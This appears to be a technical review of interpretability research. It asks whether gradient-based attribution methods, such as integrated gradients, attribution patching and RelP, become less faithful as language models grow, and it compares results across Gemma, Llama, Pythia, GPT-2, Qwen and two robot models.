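Patching several components at once is a more direct test, but the number of combinations to test rises quickly with model size. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 attention heads, or about 524,000 pairs. Llama 3.1 405B has 16,128 heads, or about 130 million pairs. Redundancy is therefore much harder to rule out in larger models, even if it is no more common in them.

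## Do gradient explanations of the input get worse in larger models?

Gradient explanations tended to get worse with size in one test, where models with 2 to 27 billion parameters had to work out a rule from examples. A comparison of GPT and OPT models with up to 6.7 billion parameters found no steady decline, and in a study of Qwen3 models the explanations changed with size in a sensible way. These studies measured different things. The rule-learning study tested whether a method picks out one decisive example, the GPT and OPT comparison measured how much damaging the high-scoring tokens changes the output, and the Qwen3 study looked at how the scores move when a larger model corrects a smaller one's mistake. The rule-learning study didn't measure how sharp the models' attention was, so the decline it found could have a cause other than sharper attention.

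### A test with one decisive example

In the test from Ye and colleagues, each prompt contains 10, 50 or 100 worked examples followed by a question. In five of the six tasks, all the examples but one fit two rules, and the remaining one shows which rule is right:

| Task | One rule | The other rule |
|---|---|---|
| Linear-or-distinct | Pick the letter in a certain position | Pick the odd one out |
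| Add-or-multiply | Add a fixed number of tokens | Multiply the number of tokens |
| Verb-object | True if the verb is "like" | True if the object is a city |
| Tense-article | True if the verb ends in "-ing" | True if the sentence starts with "The" |
| Pos-title | True if there is an adjective | True if the sentence is in title case |

The sixth task, associative recall, has no competing rules. The prompt pairs words with numbers, and the model has to repeat the number that went with a given word.

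Each task has 360 questions. The decisive example can appear anywhere except first, and an example's score is the sum of its tokens' scores. A method succeeds on the strict measure if it gives the decisive example the highest score. The looser measure also counts second place as a success, because the decisive example settles the rule only by comparison with another example. With 10 examples, random guessing would succeed 10% of the time on the strict measure and 20% on the looser one.

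Ye and colleagues used Gemma-2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, Llama-2 with 7 and 13 billion, and Mistral-7B. No method can find the influence of an example that the model ignores, so they fine-tuned each model on each task, using 1,200 practice prompts made from tokens that didn't appear in the test. They skipped this step for Gemma-2-27B on associative recall because it could already do that task. They also dropped any question the model got wrong. This removed few questions, since accuracy was above 94% in every case except Gemma-2-9B on linear-or-distinct, where it was 85.5%.

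Erasure generally worked best. Among the gradient methods, the plain gradient norm usually performed best, and integrated gradients performed worst on all six tasks. Every method performed poorly on verb-object, tense-article and pos-title.

The poor result for integrated gradients is surprising, since Sundararajan and colleagues designed the method to handle saturation. Ye and colleagues suspect that the problem is the path from a zero vector to the real prompt, because inputs partway along it may no longer pose the same task. The comparison was also uneven, because the other methods explained why the model preferred the right answer to the answer under the competing rule, while integrated gradients explained only the probability of the right answer. Every example helps raise that probability, if only by showing what an answer looks like, so the method could easily credit the wrong examples.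 Datta, Wang and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about the method in *Integrated Gradients Provides Faithful Language Model Attributions for In-Context Learning*, so it may not rank last in other set-ups.

### The effect of size and of more examples

With 10 examples per prompt, the gradient methods tended to find the decisive example less often in larger models. Ye and colleagues compared three sizes of Gemma-2 and two of Llama-2, and they show this tendency in charts without fitting a trend. They found similar patterns in the models before fine-tuning, and when they scored each example by its highest token score instead of the sum of its token scores.

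Model family may matter too. In Edin and colleagues' token-scoring results, the ordinary gradient also did worse in the larger Gemma 2 model but better in the larger Qwen 2.5 model.

Ye and colleagues also asked the model which example was the most helpful. This worked better in larger models, especially on linear-or-distinct and associative recall. However, the request included the correct answer, so a model could find the decisive example by solving the puzzle again, without using any information about how it had reached its own answer. Larger models may therefore have done better only because they are better at solving the puzzle.

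The pattern reversed for longer prompts. In Gemma-2-2B, the gradient methods held steady or improved as the number of examples went from 10 to 100, even though a random guess became much less likely to be right. Asking the model worked less and less well. This is mildly reassuring about saturation near a weight of zero. If a head spreads its attention evenly, ten times as many tokens makes each weight, and so each slope, about ten times smaller. But the slopes shrink for all the examples alike, so their ranking doesn't change.

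### Other explanations for the decline

Erasure uses no gradients, yet it also fell well short of 100%. In Gemma-2-2B, it ranked the decisive example first 92% of the time on add-or-multiply, but only 50% to 56% of the time on the other four tasks with competing rules. On three of these four, including linear-or-distinct, the model had a strong default rule, so the decisive example hardly mattered in the half of cases where the default was right. A method that found the example whenever it mattered and guessed otherwise would score about the same as erasure, at $0.5 \times 100\% + 0.5 \times 10\% = 55\%$.

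The model's default was weaker on add-or-multiply. Without the decisive example, the model was right 34.5% of the time when the rule was to add and 65.5% when it was to multiply, which fits erasure's success there. But the default was about as weak on the one remaining task, where the model was right 68.5% of the time under one rule and 31.5% under the other. Erasure still ranked the decisive example first only 51% of the time, so default rules can't be the whole explanation.

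Even so, default rules are a serious problem for the comparison by size. Suppose a small model is undecided between two rules and a larger one has a firm default. The best score a faithful method could get would be nearly 100% on the small model but about 55% on the larger one, even if gradients were equally accurate on both. Ye and colleagues' default-rule figures are for Gemma-2-2B, so they don't settle whether this happened. One could check by comparing the models only on questions where each model's default gives the wrong answer.

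Larger models may also learn from examples differently. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) removed attention heads from 12 language models to compare two mechanisms. Induction heads look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it, while function-vector heads compute a compact encoding of the task. In-context learning depended mostly on the function-vector heads, especially in larger models. If a model builds this encoding from all its examples, credit for its answer might really be spread more widely among them, although the decisive example must still affect the encoding for the model to choose the right rule.

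Fine-tuning could also have affected the sizes differently. Without the usual worked examples, the fine-tuned 2B and 9B Gemma models got 12% of add-or-multiply questions right, while the 27B model got 48.5%, close to the 50% expected from choosing between two rules at random. The 27B model had apparently learned something during fine-tuning that the smaller models still needed the prompt for. This difference probably isn't the main explanation, because the models showed similar patterns before fine-tuning.

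In a separate experiment, Ye and colleagues had an instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-27B write out its reasoning on add-or-multiply before answering. The gradient norm ranked the decisive example first only 12.4% of the time. Erasure did so 11.3% of the time, barely above chance, and assigned 82% of its total score to the written reasoning. Erasing the original example made little difference because the reasoning already contained what the model needed to answer, so saturated gradients can't explain erasure's result. Token scores will have the same problem in any model that reasons at length, whatever its size.

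On some tasks, every method except input times gradient also favoured examples at the beginning or end of the prompt. The decisive example is never first, so a stronger bias towards the first example in larger models would lower accuracy even if their attention were no sharper.

Sharp attention doesn't clearly predict failure here, because gradient still flows back through a focused head's values. In associative recall, the example the model needs to find contains the answer, so this path should give that example a high score. Yet some of the methods failed often on that task, and a saturated softmax alone can't easily explain those failures.

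### Does a confident output flatten the scores?

The output probabilities come from a softmax too, so they also saturate. This could have been severe in the test, since the Llama-2 models reached almost zero loss in fine-tuning, which means they gave the right answers probabilities close to 1. Let $q$ be the probability of the right answer and $z$ the gap between its logit and the logit of the competing answer. If only these two answers are possible, the gradient for token $i$ is

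$$\nabla_{x_i}\big(q - (1-q)\big) = 2q(1-q)\,\nabla_{x_i} z$$

The factor in front falls from 0.5 at $q = 0.5$ to 0.002 at $q = 0.999$, which makes every score 250 times smaller. Because the factor is the same for every token, the ratios between scores stay the same, and so does the ranking. Unless the scores become so small that they are lost to rounding, confidence alone can't explain why the decisive example drops in the ranking.

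With more than two possible answers, the cancellation isn't exact. Say the right answer has a probability of 0.999, the competing answer 0.0001, and a formatting token such as a line break 0.0009. The gradient then weights the comparison between the right answer and the competing answer by about 0.0002, and the comparison between the right answer and the line break by about 0.0009. Most of the score reflects why the model didn't output a line break, which has nothing to do with the rule. So it matters which tokens share the leftover probability, but not how small the total is.

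Integrated gradients is more sensitive to the model's confidence because it adds up gradients from different points along the path, each with its own factor of $q(1-q)$. If the model is certain of its answer for the last half of the path, that half contributes almost nothing, and nearly all of the score comes from heavily faded prompts. Ye and colleagues suspect that these prompts no longer pose the task. Greater confidence could therefore make integrated gradients worse even if it left the ranking by gradient norm unchanged.

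Using the logit difference $z$ as the output removes the factor. Saturation of a head's attention, by contrast, weakens only the paths that run through that head's queries and keys, so it can change the ranking.

### GPT and OPT models

In *ReAGent*, Zhao and Shan (2024) compared their own method with seven existing ones on three GPT and three OPT models. The tasks were completing a sentence whose last word depends on a much earlier word, answering questions about why a story character did something, and continuing a biography.

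Their tests randomly set some of the numbers in each token's vector to zero. The comprehensiveness test damages high-scoring tokens the most and measures how far the model's predictions for the next token move. The sufficiency test protects high-scoring tokens and measures how well the predictions survive. Zhao and Shan report both as the logarithm of the ratio to the result for random scores, so zero means no better than random and higher is better in both cases. The table gives averages over the three tasks:

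| Model | Integrated gradients, comprehensiveness | Integrated gradients, sufficiency | Input times gradient, comprehensiveness | Input times gradient, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 350M | 0.32 | −0.38 | 0.24 | −0.15 |
| OPT 1.3B | 0.33 | 0.00 | −0.12 | −0.37 |
| OPT 6.7B | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.19 | −0.13 |
| GPT-2 354M | 2.41 | 0.66 | 1.94 | −0.08 |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 3.44 | 0.97 | 2.64 | −0.18 |
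| GPT-J 6B | 2.94 | 1.15 | 1.86 | 0.37 |

None of the columns falls steadily with size in either family. The sufficiency of integrated gradients rises in both, but 13 of the 18 individual results behind that column were not significantly different from random. The gap between families is far larger than any effect of size. On comprehensiveness, integrated gradients scored at least 2.4 in every GPT model and no more than about 0.3 in any OPT model.

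The models within each family also differ in more than size. GPT-J comes from a different developer than GPT-2, and the largest OPT model was a modified version called Erebus. A size effect would have to be large to be detectable despite these differences.

One result does fit the worry that gradient explanations get worse with scale. Zhao and Shan's method, ReAGent, uses no gradients. It repeatedly replaces some of the tokens with plausible alternatives and records how much the probability of the model's next token drops. In the OPT models, ReAGent's comprehensiveness rose with size from 2.19 to 3.75 to 5.25, while that of integrated gradients stayed near the random level. On this measure, integrated gradients fell further behind what a better method could achieve as the OPT models grew. The GPT models don't show the same pattern, since ReAGent's lead over integrated gradients rose from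 0.8 to 2.0 and then fell to 1.0.

### When a larger Qwen3 model corrects a smaller one

In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined models' mistakes on standard benchmarks. For each mistake, they identified the first wrong token and a replacement that would have led the model back towards a correct answer, then measured which input tokens pushed the model towards the wrong one. Their method, AttnLRP, resembles input times gradient but changes the rules for passing scores backwards through the network's nonlinear parts, so their results don't show how well ordinary gradients would work.

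The comparison across model sizes used IFEval, a benchmark of instructions such as "do not use any commas". Qwen3-0.6B failed 265 of the sampled prompts, and about 55 of these gave a clean pair of tokens to compare. Tan and colleagues ran the same cases through the 1.7B and 4B models, which avoided most of the mistakes. On average, the words of the instruction did not count against the wrong token in the 0.6B model, but they clearly did in the larger models. In one case, the word "commas" had no weight against writing a comma in the 0.6B model but had a clear negative score in the 4B model. An 8B model was included in only one example, a coding task, where it gave much less weight than the 0.6B model to an irrelevant piece of code.

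Part of this shift was bound to happen because AttnLRP divides up the wrong token's logit minus the right token's, although its scores don't have to add up to that difference exactly. When a larger model prefers the right token, the difference becomes negative and the scores should become more negative overall. The location of the change, especially in the instruction, is more informative. The choice of cases also favors the larger models. Tan and colleagues chose cases that the 0.6B model had failed, so a different model of the same size would probably have corrected some of them too.

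They also excluded special tokens, including the beginning marker, when scaling the scores, because attention sinks often give these tokens very large values. This makes the heatmaps readable, but it leaves out the tokens that a stronger sink would affect most.

Still, the scores probably didn't turn into noise between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, since they followed the models' behaviour this closely. In the cases that the larger models failed to correct, the scores looked nearly the same at all three sizes. Tan and colleagues also report that masking about two of the top-scoring tokens was enough, on average, to turn a model away from its mistake. The type of task seemed to matter even at a fixed size. For the 0.6B model, the scores usually helped explain failures to follow instructions, but they left a substantial share of maths errors unexplained. Researchers who give their larger models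 harder problems could easily mistake this difference between tasks for an effect of scale.

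## Do gradient estimates for internal components get worse in larger models?

The results conflict. In every model family that *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) tested at several sizes, attribution patching agreed less closely with real patching in the largest model than in the smallest. But the errors that Zhang and Wang measured for the most important attention heads do not rise steadily between 124 million and 9 billion parameters, and they vary more with the task than with model size. The largest model in any of these studies has 12 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

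### The cost of finding the top components

Kramár and colleagues tested attribution patching on Pythia models with 410 million, 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 12 billion parameters. Their measure assumes that researchers check the components one at a time by real patching, starting with the highest estimate. Let $C_K$ be the number of forward passes it takes to find the $K$ components with the largest true effects, including the passes for the estimates. A perfect ranking that cost nothing to produce would need only $K$. The relative cost averages the ratio $C_K/K$ on a logarithmic scale:

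$$\text{relative cost} = \exp\left(\frac{\sum_K \frac{1}{K}\log\frac{C_K}{K}}{\sum_K \frac{1}{K}}\right)$$

A relative cost of 1 is perfect. The weights of $1/K$ stop the many minor components from dominating the average, which makes the measure very sensitive to misses at the top. Suppose only three components matter. If attribution patching ranks the first two correctly but puts the third in 50th place, the relative cost is about 1.7. If it puts the most important one in 50th place and the other two at the top, the relative cost is about 34. (Both figures leave out the few passes for the estimates.)

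Kramár and colleagues chart the relative compute needed for all four model sizes but draw no conclusion about whether it rises or falls with size. They conclude that attribution patching found the important components with less compute than the alternatives they tried, such as patching components in groups. The method was only somewhat less effective when the two prompts were unrelated snippets of text instead of a carefully matched pair.

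Even a clear rise in relative cost would be hard to interpret, because larger models have more components to search. Pythia-410M has about 98,000 neurons at each token position, and Pythia-2.8B has about 328,000. If attribution patching ranked neurons at random in both models, finding a particular important neuron would take about 3.3 times as many checks in the larger one, even though the estimates were equally useless.

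The prompts also mostly test behaviours that small models already have. For instance, Kramár and colleagues chose the city and country names so that Pythia-410M would do well on both prompts. This keeps the task the same across sizes but leaves out anything only the 12-billion-parameter model can do.

### Correlations with real patching

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues write that attribution patching loses accuracy particularly in deep models, citing Kramár and colleagues, whose paper does not draw that conclusion. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues' own measurements are better evidence. They patched the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs on 100 prompt pairs from the John and Mary task, then calculated the Pearson correlation between the estimated and true effects. This correlation is 1 if the estimates rise and fall in exact proportion to the true effects, and 0 if there is no linear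 relationship.

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.753 | 0.979 | 0.195 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.671 | 0.961 | 0.551 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.740 | 0.461 | 0.006 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.728 | 0.981 | 0.507 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.695 | 0.879 | 0.501 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.684 | 0.933 | 0.717 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.230 | 0.395 | 0.471 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.391 | 0.942 | 0.910 |

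For GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2, which were each tested in more than one size, all nine correlations are lower in the largest model than in the smallest. This is the best evidence that attribution patching gets worse with size. Some of the drops are tiny, though, and the GPT-2 correlations don't fall steadily. The one for MLP outputs nearly triples from Small to Medium before dropping to almost zero in Large.

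Size can't be the only factor, because Gemma 2 2B is about three times as large as GPT-2 Large and its estimates for attention and MLP outputs are far better. Depth doesn't explain the pattern well either. The correlation for attention outputs is 0.961 in GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, but 0.395 in Qwen2-7B, which has 28. Qwen2-7B may be unusually hard to estimate, since the corrected method that Rezaei Jafari and colleagues propose also got its lowest scores on that model.

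A single bad estimate can also make a Pearson correlation low. For example, if half of 1,000 components have a true effect of 0.1 and the other half have a true effect of −0.1, exact estimates give a correlation of 1. Changing one estimate from 0.1 to 10 lowers the correlation to 0.33, even though the other 999 are still exact. Something similar may have happened with the MLP outputs in GPT-2 Small, where both Nanda and Rezaei Jafari et al. found that the estimates for the first MLP layer were especially poor. A correlation can also be high when the estimates are poor, because multiplying them all by the same positive number, such as one half, doesn't change it.

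### The five most important heads

Zhang and Wang's error for the five most important heads, the measure on which GIM did badly, does count errors of scale. If $I_i$ is the true effect of component $i$ and $\hat{I}_i$ is the estimate, the error is

$$\text{top-5 error} = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i \in \text{top 5}} |\hat{I}_i - I_i|}{\max_j I_j - \min_j I_j}$$

If the true effects range from −0.2 to 0.8 and the five estimates are off by 0.2 on average, the error is 20%. Zhang and Wang's results for the attention heads of six models, without any correction, were:

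| Model | John and Mary | Comparing years | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | 18.1% | 44.1% | – |
| Pythia-410M | 22.3% | 35.7% | 68.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.8% | – | 41.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 16.5% | 7.4% | 51.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8% | 19.5% | 53.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | – | – | 60.8% |

On the John and Mary task, the error stays between 15% and 22%, even though Llama 3.1 8B is about 65 times as large as GPT-2. On comparing years, the two largest models have the smallest errors. The error depends more on the task than on model size, averaging 18% for John and Mary and 55% for facts. If a researcher tested small models on John and Mary and large models on facts, the error would rise steeply with size, mostly because the task changed.

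The table's only comparison within a model family is between Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, where the error on facts is about 9 percentage points higher in the larger model. This is consistent with estimates getting worse with scale, but it covers only one task, and Zhang and Wang tested the differences between methods rather than between sizes. The top five heads are also a more select group in the larger model, making up 0.7% of its 672 heads compared with 2.4% of 208 in the smaller one. If exceptionally large effects are harder to estimate, this difference in selection alone could raise the error.

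The other comparisons have an additional problem. For facts and years, Zhang and Wang corrupted the prompt by replacing the token at position 3 with a random one. The word at that position depends on how a model splits up the text. In their example about a war that lasted from one year to another, it is "lasted" or "from", depending on whether the count includes a beginning marker, so the year doesn't change. The patch therefore measures how the model reacts to a garbled sentence more than how it compares years. Gemma's 7.4% is especially hard to compare with the rest because Gemma splits a two-digit number into separate tokens and Zhang and Wang considered the task unsuitable for it.

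Their rankings of the heads give a similarly mixed picture. For the John and Mary task, they report Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs of heads in the right order minus the share in the wrong order:

| Model | Heads | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 144 | 0.57 | 78% |
| Pythia-410M | 384 | 0.35 | 68% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 208 | 0.65 | 83% |
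| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 0.41 | 70% |

The two models with the most heads have the lowest correlations, and one of them is among the smallest by parameter count. A model with more heads may have more with almost no effect on the task, and ranking those correctly is difficult and unimportant. The top of the ranking matters more. On average, attribution patching found 78% of the five most important heads in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 88% in GPT-2, 82% in Pythia-410M and 87% in Gemma 2 2B. Llama, the largest model, did worst, but not by much. Picking five of its 1,024 heads at random would find about 0.5% of them. On facts, Zhang and Wang report this figure for three models. The smallest, Pythia-410M, did worst at 31%, while Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B were at 47% and 46%.

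Serious misses also happen in the smallest model. One head in GPT-2 detects repeated tokens, such as the second mention of a name. It has the seventh-largest effect on the John and Mary task. Attribution patching underestimates that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranks the head 27th, so a researcher who checked only the top 20 would miss it.

### Heads, neurons and whole layers

The kind of component matters more than size in Zhang and Wang's broader tests, which used random-token corruption and covered all the heads or a sample of the neurons. They report the median relative error, so these figures describe typical components and not the most important ones:

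| Component | GPT-2 | Pythia-410M | Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 5.1% | 4.1% | – |
| Neurons, before the nonlinear function | 32.8% | 35.2% | 35.4% |
| Neurons, after the nonlinear function | – | 4.3% | 6.2% |
| Residual stream | 42.1% | 45.4% | – |

The two Pythia models belong to the same family but differ sevenfold in size. Their errors for neurons before the nonlinear function are almost identical, at 35.2% and 35.4%. For neurons after the function, the error rises from 4.3% in the smaller model to 6.2% in the larger one. The confidence intervals (3.7% to 4.9% and 5.4% to 7.0%) don't overlap, so this increase is probably real. But it is small compared with the difference between patching the same neurons before and after the function, which is eightfold in Pythia-410M.

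The two studies may disagree partly because they patched components of different sizes. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues patched the outputs of attention and MLP layers and the entire residual stream, while most of Zhang and Wang's comparisons use single heads or neurons. Kramár and colleagues expect gradients to work better on small components, because patching a whole layer changes the network more. Perhaps increasing model size worsens the estimates for whole layers much more than those for single heads. Testing this would require both kinds of patch in the same models, and Qwen2-7B would be a good first model to test.

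The way researchers corrupt the prompt can also distort a comparison. With random replacement tokens, the median error in Pythia-1B was 42.6%, about ten times the figure for heads in Pythia-410M. But the error in Pythia-1B was 12.8% when Zhang and Wang took the replacement activations from other prompts, and 13.8% when they set the activations to zero. They treat the 42.6% as an outlier because it comes from only 320 measurements with unusually large patches.

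However, the raw length of a patch doesn't reliably predict the error across models. A typical patch moved a head's activation 6.6 times as far in Gemma 2 2B as in GPT-2, yet Gemma's top-5 error on the John and Mary task was slightly lower. The error depends on how much the network's response curves over that distance, which can be quite different in two models even when the patches are the same length.

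### Circuit scores

*MIB* (2025) reports that in the original tests of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, attribution methods and methods that learn which components to keep did better than other approaches. Researchers later competed on the benchmark in a shared task. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods worked particularly well, as did filtering out components whose contributions were unstable.

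Zhang and Wang used ordinary attribution patching to score the connections between components on part of the benchmark. The first score is the average faithfulness ratio (higher is better), and the second is the average distance between that ratio and 1 (lower is better).

| Model | John and Mary, first score | John and Mary, second score | Multiple choice, first score | Multiple choice, second score |
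|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1.19 | 0.035 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.27 | 0.041 | 0.86 | 0.086 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.28 | 0.045 | 1.47 | 0.071 |

The two scores for GPT-2 come from different circuits, so they don't contradict each other, even though a ratio that averages 1.19 must be at least 0.19 away from 1 on average. The circuit for the first score keeps the connections with the most positive estimates, which favours those that push towards the right answer, while the circuit for the second keeps the connections with the largest estimates of either sign.

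As the models get larger, the second score gets slightly worse on the John and Mary task but better on multiple-choice questions. The first score on John and Mary is by far the lowest for Qwen2.5-0.5B, the middle model by size. There is no sign of a consistent trend across the three models, which come from three different families.

Circuit scores are also a poor way to compare gradient accuracy across model sizes. GPT-2 has about 32,000 connections and Qwen2.5-0.5B about 180,000, so a circuit with 1% of the connections has about 325 in GPT-2 and 1,800 in Qwen. If a task needs roughly the same number of connections in both models, the larger circuit can include more unneeded connections and still contain the necessary ones, so it could score well even if the gradient estimates were worse.

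### Two robot models

Architecture can make a very large difference between models of similar size. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, studied two models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Both combine a vision-language model of roughly 2 to 3 billion parameters with a separate transformer that generates the movements. Wulff and Cangelosi changed the instructions, for example by replacing "left" with "right" or deleting the text, and patched the attention outputs in the movement generator.

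The correlation between attribution patching and real patching was 0.946 in Nvidia's GR00T N1.7. In the other model, π0.5, it was 0.089, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The rank correlations were close to these values, at 0.972 and 0.097, so a few extreme values can't explain the difference between the models.

Changes of direction caused some of the worst errors in π0.5. In four layers, the estimated effects were close to zero, between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while the true effects were strongly negative. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest a threshold or saturation effect, which would be the kind of false negative expected if gradient estimates get worse with scale. But leaving out these changes raised the rank correlation only to 0.251 and barely changed the Pearson correlation.

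GR00T N1.7 brings the instruction into the movement generator through dedicated layers, while π0.5 lets the generator and the language model share attention. Wulff and Cangelosi don't claim that this difference caused the disagreement, since the models differ in other ways too. They also used attribution patching to choose which layers to check by real patching. If attribution patching missed an important layer, their comparison could have left it out, so the true agreement in GR00T N1.7 might be lower than 0.946.

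Neither model is a normal language model, and both correlations come from patching inside the movement generator. Still, the two correlations differ by more than any two sizes do in the John and Mary results. A result from one architecture is therefore weak evidence about another, even for models of about the same size.

### Checking estimates in models too large to patch fully

A convincing test of whether size matters would use one model family, with the same prompts and kinds of component at every size, and would report errors for the most important components as well as typical ones. The obstacle is the compute needed to measure the true effects against which the estimates are checked. Patching each attention head in Llama 3.1 405B once for each of 100 prompt pairs would take about 1.6 million forward passes.

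Checking gradient estimates on only a few components or prompts takes less compute but is riskier. In a small example on GPT-2, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) shows that a few components account for most of the error. A random sample could easily miss them and make the estimates look more accurate than they are. The same components also tend to have similar errors on every prompt of a task, so averaging over more prompts won't cancel those errors.

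Kramár and colleagues offer a way to bound the size of the effects that attribution patching could have missed, without patching every component separately. They set aside the components with the highest estimates, then patch random subsets of the rest, including each component with a small probability such as 1% or 3%. For each component, they compare the average effect of the subsets that contain it with the average effect of those that don't. A statistical test then gives an upper bound on the largest effect among the remaining components, at a chosen confidence level such as 99%.

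They tried this on Pythia-12B with a top group of 1,024 components. If there was a large false negative, the bound settled near the false negative's true size reasonably early; otherwise, it kept falling as they patched more subsets. For a task with many prompt pairs, this took much less computation than checking the top 1,024 components on every pair, because each random subset needs only one pair. The same approach could give at least a rough answer for models with far more than 12 billion parameters.

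Like ordinary patching, this approach can miss two redundant components, because patching them affects the output only when a subset includes both. Kramár and colleagues show that pairwise interactions shift a component's estimate by the chance of inclusion times its total interaction with the others. If the chance of inclusion is 1%, and patching both components lowers the output by 1 while patching either alone does nothing, each gets an average estimate of only −0.01.

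## Does the error come from attention or from the rest of the network?

In GPT-2, much of the error in attribution patching seems to come from normalization and activation functions. Correcting for them brings the estimates close to the results of real patching, even when attention is handled as before. In Qwen2-7B, a similar correction leaves a large error, and attention is the main nonlinear step it doesn't correct for. Attention could therefore be the cause in that model, but the existing tests are inconclusive.

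### Changing the backward pass to look for a cause

Attribution patching uses the slope of every nonlinear step between a component and the output. A researcher can replace the slope for one kind of step, without changing the model, and compare the new estimates with real patching. If they agree better, the original slope probably caused some of the error, but an incorrect replacement can also improve agreement by offsetting some other error.

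Layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for explaining neural networks, provides a set of such rules. It treats the model's output as an amount of relevance and passes it back one layer at a time, dividing it among each layer's inputs according to their contributions. The rules aim to keep the total constant. An input with activation $a_i$ receives $a_i\rho_i$, where the coefficient $\rho_i$ does the job of a slope. In RelP, short for relevance patching, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues put this coefficient where attribution patching has the gradient:

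$$\hat{I}_{\text{RelP}}(n) = (n_{\text{patch}} - n_{\text{original}}) \cdot \rho(n)$$

This still takes only two forward passes and one backward pass. Most of the rules hold one factor constant:

| Step | Rule |
|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | Use the ordinary gradient |
| Normalization | Hold the divisor constant |
| Activation function | Write the function as $x \cdot g(x)$ and hold $g(x)$ constant |
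| Gate | Halve the gradient of the product |
| Attention | Hold the attention weights constant |

The normalization rule matters most when a patch changes a vector's direction but not its length. Suppose normalization rescales every vector to length 1, and a patch changes the vector (1, 0) to (0, 1). Both already have length 1, so the result should be (0, 1). The gradient predicts (1, 1), because rescaling cancels very small changes to the first entry. Holding the divisor constant gives the correct prediction, (0, 1). Kramár and colleagues expected holding it constant to help with patches to the residual stream, but left the test to future work.

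The rule for activation functions is cruder. GPT-2 uses an activation function called GELU, which multiplies $x$ by the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. At $x = -1$, its slope is −0.08. If a patch raises $x$ from −1 to 2, the output rises by 2.11, but the gradient predicts a fall of 0.25. The rule uses a slope of 0.16 and predicts a rise of 0.48, which is much too small but in the right direction. It is exact only for a patch that sets $x$ to zero.

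### What freezing attention can reveal

An attention head might attend to two tokens, the second with a score of 0 and a value of 0. If a patch to the first token lowers its value from 3 to 2 and its score by 10, the patch affects the head's output through both the value and the softmax.

| First token's score | True change in output | Ordinary gradient | Frozen attention weights |
|---|---|---|---|
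| 0 to −10 | −1.50 | −8.00 | −0.50 |
| 8 to −2 | −2.76 | −1.01 | −1.00 |

In the first row, the head starts at the steepest point of the softmax curve. The gradient through the softmax contributes −7.5, which is far too much. Freezing the attention weights removes this contribution and reduces the error from 6.5 to 1.0. In the second row, the softmax is saturated and its gradient contributes only −0.01, so freezing the weights changes almost nothing, even though the true effect is nearly three times the estimate.

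Freezing the attention weights is therefore a poor test for saturation. It can expose a softmax that passes back too much gradient, but a saturated softmax passes back hardly any, so freezing removes almost nothing. If frozen and unfrozen scores agree, attention may be harmless or saturated. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) reports that freezing hardly changed the rankings in STATE, a model of single cells, with correlations of 0.999 and 0.946 between the two versions. These correlations alone don't show whether the attention gradients were accurate.

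### RelP's gains came without freezing attention

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues list the attention rule among those available but did not use it in any of their models. For GPT-2 and Pythia, they changed only normalization and activation functions, and for Qwen2 and Gemma 2 they also halved the gradients at gates. These are RelP's correlations with real patching on the John and Mary task:

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
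|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.968 | 0.962 | 0.992 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.884 | 0.982 | 0.993 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.853 | 0.965 | 0.956 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.898 | 0.986 | 0.967 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.874 | 0.903 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.922 | 0.965 | 0.981 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.549 | 0.569 | 0.622 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.769 | 0.956 | 0.952 |

RelP beat attribution patching in 23 of these 24 cases, all except attention outputs in GPT-2 Small. The largest gain was for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, where the correlation rose from 0.006 to 0.956.

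The result for attention outputs in GPT-2 Large is more informative about the cause. Attribution patching's correlation for these outputs fell from 0.979 in GPT-2 Small to 0.461 in GPT-2 Large, while RelP scored 0.965 in the large model using the ordinary softmax gradient. The softmax slopes in the later layers must therefore have been good enough, at least for this task, and the decline must have come from the other nonlinear steps rather than from sharper attention. This fits Zhang and Wang's finding that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to a patch.

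In Qwen2, by contrast, RelP improved the estimates for the 7B model, but all three correlations are still far below those for the 0.5B model. The softmax could still be causing this decline, because RelP doesn't correct it. If anything, the remaining decline makes attention a more likely cause. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues suggest studying gradients in self-attention more closely, because RelP's gains were smaller for attention outputs than for the residual stream and MLP outputs.

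The difference could also have other causes. The rules for activation functions and gates are approximations and may suit Qwen2-7B badly, and a few extreme values could lower a Pearson correlation. Holding the attention weights fixed during real patching, as well as in the estimates, would help narrow down the cause, because both sides of the comparison would then leave out the softmax. If the correlations for Qwen2-7B rose to about the level of the 0.5B model, attention would be the likely cause of the difference.

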